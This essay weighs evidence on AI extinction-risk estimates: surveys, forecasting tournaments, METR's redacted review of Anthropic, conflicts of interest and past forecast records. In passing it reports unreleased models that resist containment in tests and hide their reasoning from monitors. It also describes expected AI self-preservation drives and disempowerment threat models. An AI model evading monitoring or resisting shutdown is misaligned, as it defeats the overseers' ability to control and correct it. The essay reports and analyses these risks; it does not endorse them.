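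People like Dietterich could have changed the result only by a limited amount. Grace estimates that about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. Of those who answered, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If everyone who left had answered 0%, that share would still be about 49%, and the median would be just under 5%.

A far larger number never opened the survey, and some of them may have recognised the organisers and guessed that it would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitation, sometimes using none and sometimes using those of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and others. The response rate before reminders stayed between 8% and 9% whichever logos she used, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment.

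Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI. This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result, but it makes the 5% less useful as a forecast. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, many of them may be using 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risk.

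Dietterich objected that respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The question about extremely good and bad outcomes does include that assumption, but the three versions of the extinction question do not. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The general version is vague, but respondents gave higher probabilities on the version that named a mechanism.

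Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that junior people were more likely to respond, and the low response rate among highly cited researchers supports this. The imbalance probably matters little, since the team found that most such characteristics were barely related to people's forecasts. Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish only at those conferences could not take part, so we don't know how they would have answered.

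Several critics mentioned that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as a major threat. Grace replied that such work is easy to fund, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The XPT had a more direct connection with the movement, because about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

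### Surveys of people who already care

Self-selection can have a far greater effect when people choose to come to an event or belong to a small field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from *Thousands of AI Authors*. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times ESPAI's median. Self-selection is probably a large part of the reason, but other differences between the surveys may also have contributed. The organisers added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

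Two surveys of AI safety researchers show how hard it is to separate the effects of question wording from those of the choice of respondents. In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett wrote to prominent researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI invited people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and four other groups to take a separate survey.

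| | Clarke and colleagues | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 135 | About 117 |
| Responses | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
| Answer format | A list of probabilities | Any number |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

Clarke and colleagues asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by deliberate misuse. The figures for Bensinger come from a question about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. His question covered fewer causes, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was three times as high.

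Bensinger suspected that the numbers were high partly because of him. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had read his arguments for this in an online discussion. They may have given higher numbers to fit in or because they had his in mind. But they did not simply repeat his views. He also asked about the harm from doing too little technical safety research, and 58% of respondents from five leading organisations put that risk above 10%. He had once predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at those organisations would do so for a similar risk.

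Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI, whose mean answer was 80%, raised the overall mean. They had less effect on the median, which was still 26% among respondents who named a different employer. The answer format may have mattered more. Clarke and colleagues' list of options began at 0.0001% and had fourteen below 10% but only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought would make low answers seem normal. The respondents also differed, because Clarke and colleagues had invited people from more organisations that do not focus mainly on advanced AI.

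Nobody assigned respondents to the two surveys at random, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. How respondents interpreted the question could alone account for a lot. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% but said the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the question.

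## Who counts as an expert, and how should their interests be weighed?

ESPAI's respondents qualified as experts by publishing at AI venues, the XPT's superforecasters by making accurate predictions, and the summit's attendees by leading or shaping work on AI safety. All of them know something about the risk of disempowerment, but they know different things. For AI to take power from humanity against its wishes, someone has to build a capable enough system, the system has to act against human interests, and people have to fail to stop it. The probability of disempowerment by this route is

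P(capable AI) × P(it acts against human interests, given capable AI) × P(people fail to stop it, given both)

Each factor calls for a different kind of knowledge, and turning that knowledge into probabilities is a further skill.

| Competence | Who tends to have it | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | Whether and when capable AI will arrive |
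| Studying how AI systems fail | Alignment and security researchers | Whether it will act against human interests, and whether its makers would notice |
| Knowing how societies respond to technology | Historians, political scientists, regulators | Whether people would stop it in time |
| Forecasting | Superforecasters | How to turn uncertain evidence about all three factors into probabilities |

Someone who gives the three factors 50%, 40% and 25% multiplies them to get 5%. If she is an engineer, she may have excellent reasons for the 50% and be guessing at the 25%. If the last figure should be 2.5%, her answer is ten times too high, and her knowledge of building AI would not help her find the mistake. LEAP's experts disagreed about a question of this kind, whether early accidents would frighten governments into acting. A historian of nuclear or aviation safety might know more about that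 than they do.

Some people have two of these competences and a few may have three, but nobody has shown all four on a superintelligence, because nobody has had one to work with. Engineers and safety researchers learn from AI that already exists. Historians learn from technologies that could not plan against their users, and superforecasters earned their title mostly by predicting events no more than two years ahead.

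### Does knowing about AI safety make researchers more worried?

Most people who build AI do not study how it might escape human control, so their doubts about the danger could come from not knowing the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

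Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But at least 20% of respondents held views from both clusters, since 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are generally overstated.

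Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals. For example, an AI with the goal of curing cancer and an AI with the goal of winning at chess both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither can succeed once it is off. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. Field's abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

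Respondents who knew more about AI safety were less sceptical of the risks. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. In the paper's conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

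The causation could also run the other way, because people read about what already worries them. People who know the term "Saturn return" probably believe in astrology more than most, and people who know what a vaccine adjuvant does probably trust vaccines more than most. Astrology is false and vaccines work, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the knowledgeable group is right.

The few safety researchers in Field's study could have produced most of the correlation by themselves. They made up 9% of the sample, and their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose that they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than the others did, and that knowledge was unrelated to concern within each group. The correlation across the whole sample would still be nearly −0.2.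 Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the study, and people seldom choose a career in AI safety unless the subject already worries them.

An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether learning the arguments changes minds. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the news article. This is only weak evidence against the view that knowledge raises concern, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached that part of the survey, or about 22 per passage.

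People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents barely recognised the term "instrumental convergence", 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the theory predicts. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. If not knowing safety research discredits the sceptics, this gap should count against the most concerned respondents too.

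The survey therefore gives little reason to expect that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. But it is a reason to be careful with the opinions of AI researchers in general, because many of them have never come across the main argument that AI would resist control, so they cannot have rejected it.

### Company researchers and academics

People who work at AI companies tend to have a different view of how fast AI will progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They feared that AI would build successively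 better AI until people could no longer keep up.

Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research. The academics were divided, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the difference. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had seen first-hand one objection after another turn out to be false. Others noted that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have to impress investors. Academics face pressures too. A professor said colleagues take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and a doctoral student said anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

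People who have left the companies could help distinguish between these explanations. Company researchers should keep their views after leaving if inside evidence persuaded them, but should move towards the academics' views if salaries and colleagues were responsible. The four former employees held mixed views, and the group is too small to settle the question.

### What insiders know

Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected AI companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies keep their most capable models private, the best evidence about those models will also stay private.

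METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done the most thorough outside review of such evidence so far. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks until 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This supports the company researchers' view that AI would speed up AI research, though METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

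Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's staff wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make the report hard to verify, and wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that protecting secrets from competitors is no reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee.

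The missing evidence does not settle whether AI will destroy humanity. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which mostly concern how soon capable AI will arrive. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the same evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, though they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

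Private evidence can still change how a public claim should be read. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but conveyed more confidence than the company had.

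Employees are another source of inside information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her about models that are difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some of these people thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

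These accounts come from people with inside knowledge, and neither company disputed them in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Still, Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, so a journalist could find two dozen worried sources even if only one employee in a hundred were worried. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell how many saw the tests themselves and how many heard about them from the same colleague.

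Insiders' impressions are also not always a good measure of risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic was using the survey to support a reassuring conclusion, so the same caution applies to insiders who are not worried.

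### What an interest does to a claim

Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of AI has something to gain from what people believe about it. Such an interest makes a person's claims weaker evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures how much weaker.

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A disinterested expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. His warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises her estimate to 31%. An expert whose job depends on warnings might give one 95% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. His warning is only about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises her estimate to 15%. If he would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, she should ignore it and stay at 10%. She has no reason to go lower, because an unreliable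 warning is not evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to a reassurance from someone who profits when people are unworried. If either expert offers an argument or data that she can check herself, she can judge it without trusting him.

AI companies benefit from seeming powerful, which impresses investors and customers, and from seeming safe, which keeps regulators away. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have boasted in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic instead published a more modest description, which suited a company that had set itself an early warning threshold. Knowing that a company has an interest is therefore of little use without knowing which statement that interest favours.

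The redactions make METR's independence more important, because readers have to rely on its judgement where they can't see the evidence. In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be very expensive. SE Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding to a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR added in November that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions.

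These ties give METR reasons to go easy on Anthropic, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its reassurances. METR has made several criticisms. In May it judged that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and in November it disclosed how extensive the redactions were. SE Gyges' case is stronger against METR as a regulator than against METR as a source of information, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

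Safety organisations would lose donations and staff if people stopped worrying about AI. Field's survey shows how such an interest can enter research without dishonesty. A fellowship for AI safety researchers funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample, and the study concluded that sceptics may not know enough about AI safety. That conclusion would suit the funder whether or not it were true. Many people in the field took their jobs because they were already worried, so their salaries did not create the belief, but they do provide a financial reason to keep it.

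Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun put the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, a company with much to lose from strict regulation. Other critics have a competing cause. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that when AI insiders warn of extinction, someone is probably benefiting from the hype. She wants more attention for harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud and blackmail with fake images. Readers who stop worrying about extinction might worry about those harms instead, so by her own test she has an interest as well. Her objection that nobody has calculated these numbers from data still needs an answer on its merits.

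### Were the September warnings marketing?

The timing of Hubinger's post is less suspicious than it looks. Axios noted that the post came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and warning that a product might kill everyone makes it sound powerful. But Hinton and Elon Musk had given probabilities of up to 20% well before then, and Amodei had given Axios his 25% the year before. People in the industry issue such warnings so often that some were bound to come shortly before the listing.

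The two men's posts are hard to explain as marketing. An advertiser might hint that a product is dangerously capable, but would be unlikely to add that the company has no plan for controlling the product's successor, as Hubinger did, or that the company should not be deciding alone whether to build one, as Coxon did. The posts also brought political trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged to have senators briefed on AI's dangers the following week.

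Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares began to vest. This makes his statement more credible, because someone who thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to wait. He gained an enormous audience, which can bring money and status, but few people who resign could count on that. Although he kept his OpenAI equity, his resignation is on balance good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

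Hubinger made no such sacrifice, since he kept his job, but we can infer little from that about whether he is sincere. Someone who believes their company might help to kill everyone could reasonably stay to make superintelligence safer if they expect others to build it anyway, though some would call staying hypocritical.

A subtler version of the marketing theory is still plausible. If AI companies attract people who already believe that AI will transform or end the world, many of their employees will sincerely predict it, and the companies will benefit from seeming important without anyone planning a campaign. This is a reason to give less weight to how many insiders agree, but not to assume that they are lying.

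Sincere people can also be wrong. Among several thousand employees, a few would probably resign in alarm even if the technology were harmless, so Coxon's resignation is much better evidence about his beliefs than about AI. He and Hubinger are still worth hearing on how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to control, because Coxon trained large models and Hubinger studies how they go wrong. But their work doesn't make them experts on whether governments would step in before it was too late.

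## How accurate have past forecasts of AI been?

Sincere, well-informed people can still be poor forecasters, and an outsider can test this by comparing their past predictions with what happened. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, but many of the people who give probabilities for it have also predicted test scores, revenues and inventions, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed.

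### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The largest test so far comes from the XPT, in which superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers, covering AI, green technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile.

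Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Three questions were about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

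| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65,

and confidence in the experts' view would rise from 50% to more than 98%.

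The four results were not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all four questions. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which raises confidence in their view to between 67% and 80%. The best estimate of the ratio is probably a little higher, because reading comprehension and olympiad mathematics are different skills, but it is far below 65 to 1.

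Even this modest lead may not come from better knowledge. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where they were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. If specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, AI experts will look like better forecasters whenever AI happens to advance quickly.

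The typical member of neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always predicts no change will score well on such questions but miss every catastrophe.

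### From test scores to extinction

The XPT results show how well each group predicted AI's abilities, which bears on whether very capable AI will arrive. But extinction also requires that the AI acts against human interests and that people fail to stop it, and no score in the table is evidence of how well anyone can judge those. Similarly, someone who correctly predicts that cars will get faster has not shown that she can predict road deaths, which also depend on brakes, roads and laws. Multiplying the odds that the experts are right about extinction by 65, or even by 2, would therefore be a mistake.

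If the superforecasters had foreseen the next three years of AI progress, their estimate of the extinction risk would probably have been higher, but it might well have stayed below the experts' 3%. Even when they assumed that AGI or something similar would exist by 2070, they raised their estimate only to 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters were also no more accurate than the experts on the questions used to measure accuracy. These results undermine the common argument that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust because superforecasters are better at forecasting.

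The 38 questions resolved so far measure skill too roughly to show that accuracy and worry about AI are unrelated, partly because many of them were about things that barely changed. A better test will come in 2030, when the next questions resolve. On one of these, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists.

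### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but we can learn something about forecasters' earlier estimates from how they revise them. In ESPAI's 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date moved only one year earlier by 2022, to 2060, but Grace and colleagues found that it had moved another 13 years earlier by 2023, to 2047. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for the full automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

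The same researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they expected AI to do 21 earlier than they had before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have changed researchers' general expectations for AI more than their view of what it would do next.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she repeatedly moves her date earlier, she is probably reacting too little each time. The AGI dates that individuals publish have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows them moving earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026.

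Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI over five years. They think this agreement between independent methods makes the earlier dates more credible, but it does so only slightly, because survey respondents, traders and modellers were all reacting to the same new AI systems and could read one another's forecasts. They also warn that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved for anyone to check how well calibrated they are.

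Mathematics provides one of the few early checks. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

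Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so people may disagree about whether AI solved the problem or only helped. Respondents also gave 2050 as the year by which the chance would reach 50%, so they must have given some probability to earlier years. Even so, their forecast was far off, as the result came in three years instead of 27.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

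The LEAP panel had much more recent information and was also surprised. In August and September 2025, its members estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The proof came fourteen months after the survey closed.

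The panellists' written reasons show what went wrong. Some gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award. That doubt concerned the award process, and the question may indeed resolve later than the problem was solved. Others thought such problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that current kinds of AI could not help to produce, and they were wrong. Many of those who gave high figures relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a different problem, about the flow of fluids. They were right to expect rapid progress, but their main evidence concerned a different company and problem.

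A LEAP forecast about software also looks too low. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. When a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Participants forecast the record for the end of the year, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

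Superforecasters seem to have learned from such surprises. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, two years before the experts' date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. Their caution in 2022 about AI progress is therefore a poor guide to their current views.

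Forecasters who worry about AI might be expected to exaggerate what it will do. In a survey of 421 people in late 2024 and early 2025, three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

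| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software engineering problems solved | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
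| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were close on most of the tests and overestimated progress on only one. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned, partly because the survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did so. Their clearest overestimate was of how many Americans shared their concern, as far fewer did than they had expected.

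These results are good evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they overrate it, but they are not evidence that the fear is justified. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted a year of test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Their accuracy therefore could not show which group was right even about timing, which is much easier to forecast than extinction.

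The best-known alarming forecast of this period is AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. The best score on a software engineering test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

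By August 2026, the team put the pace at 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also expected China to merge its AI projects and put far more effort into acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but that does not appear to have happened. Public concern had again risen less than they predicted.

The forecasters graded themselves, and their score depends on the method. In the first assessment, averaging the individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. For the second, they dropped some older predictions. But they published the details, and even 65% is a respectable result for a scenario that many people thought absurdly fast. At the pace ESPAI's respondents expected in 2023, AI would not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis for decades. AI 2027's most important predictions, about what superintelligence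 would do once it exists, are still untested.

A similar essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would become less important.

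### The records of individuals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent forecaster worried about AI, has made some of the most strikingly wrong predictions. He founded the institute that became MIRI and did as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone, an outcome he now considers almost certain. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's early predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022).

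In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet "no later than 2010", and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario in which a few programmers in a basement have a deep insight and, without much computing power, build an AI that rewrites itself and soon transforms the world. Progress since then has required vast amounts of computing power and data.

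Hanson was the sceptic in that debate, and his emphasis on computing power and knowledge has held up better. But he also praised CYC, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end and which bears little resemblance to the systems that later succeeded.

Garfinkel admitted from the start that he had cherry-picked his examples. In a later comment, he conceded that he had not properly supported his claim that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers, and said he might remove one example, about a theoretical argument. But he still thought the record showed "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, so he was not arguing that AI is safe.

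Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. He argued that Yudkowsky had seen before almost anyone else that AI could be dangerous, and that many researchers later agreed with much of what he said. Ngo therefore suggested adjusting Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence but still taking his ideas very seriously.

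Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained why the exact number matters. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic from causing extinction is worth only a ten-thousandth as much as it would be without AI, because it makes a difference only in the remaining 0.01% of cases. If the chance is 50%, it is still worth half as much. Ngo's reply is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it is weak evidence for a probability near 100%. Yudkowsky's early record is also a reason to distrust his confidence.

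Other worried forecasters have done better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, forecast in 2021 what AI would be like through 2026. A reader who didn't check the date might take his forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The blog's author worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, so this assessment isn't independent. Kokotajlo has also changed his dates in both directions. By the end of 2025, his median estimate for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones had moved later, to late 2029. By spring 2026, he had moved it earlier, to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

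Sceptics about AI's abilities have also been wrong. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about those problems. LEAP quotes a panellist who relied on this remark. Seventeen months later, Claude had helped to solve one of the problems. The remark was about mathematics, so its inaccuracy does not show that sceptics are wrong about extinction. Yudkowsky's mistaken forecast about nanotechnology is more similar to his present forecast about AI, because in both he predicts that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

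Nobody has compiled a complete record of either side's forecasts. Almost every public figure has made embarrassing predictions in old blog posts or interviews, so a short list of failures mostly reflects whose predictions its author chose to examine. Forecasts that people made on the same questions at the same time, as in the XPT, are much better evidence.

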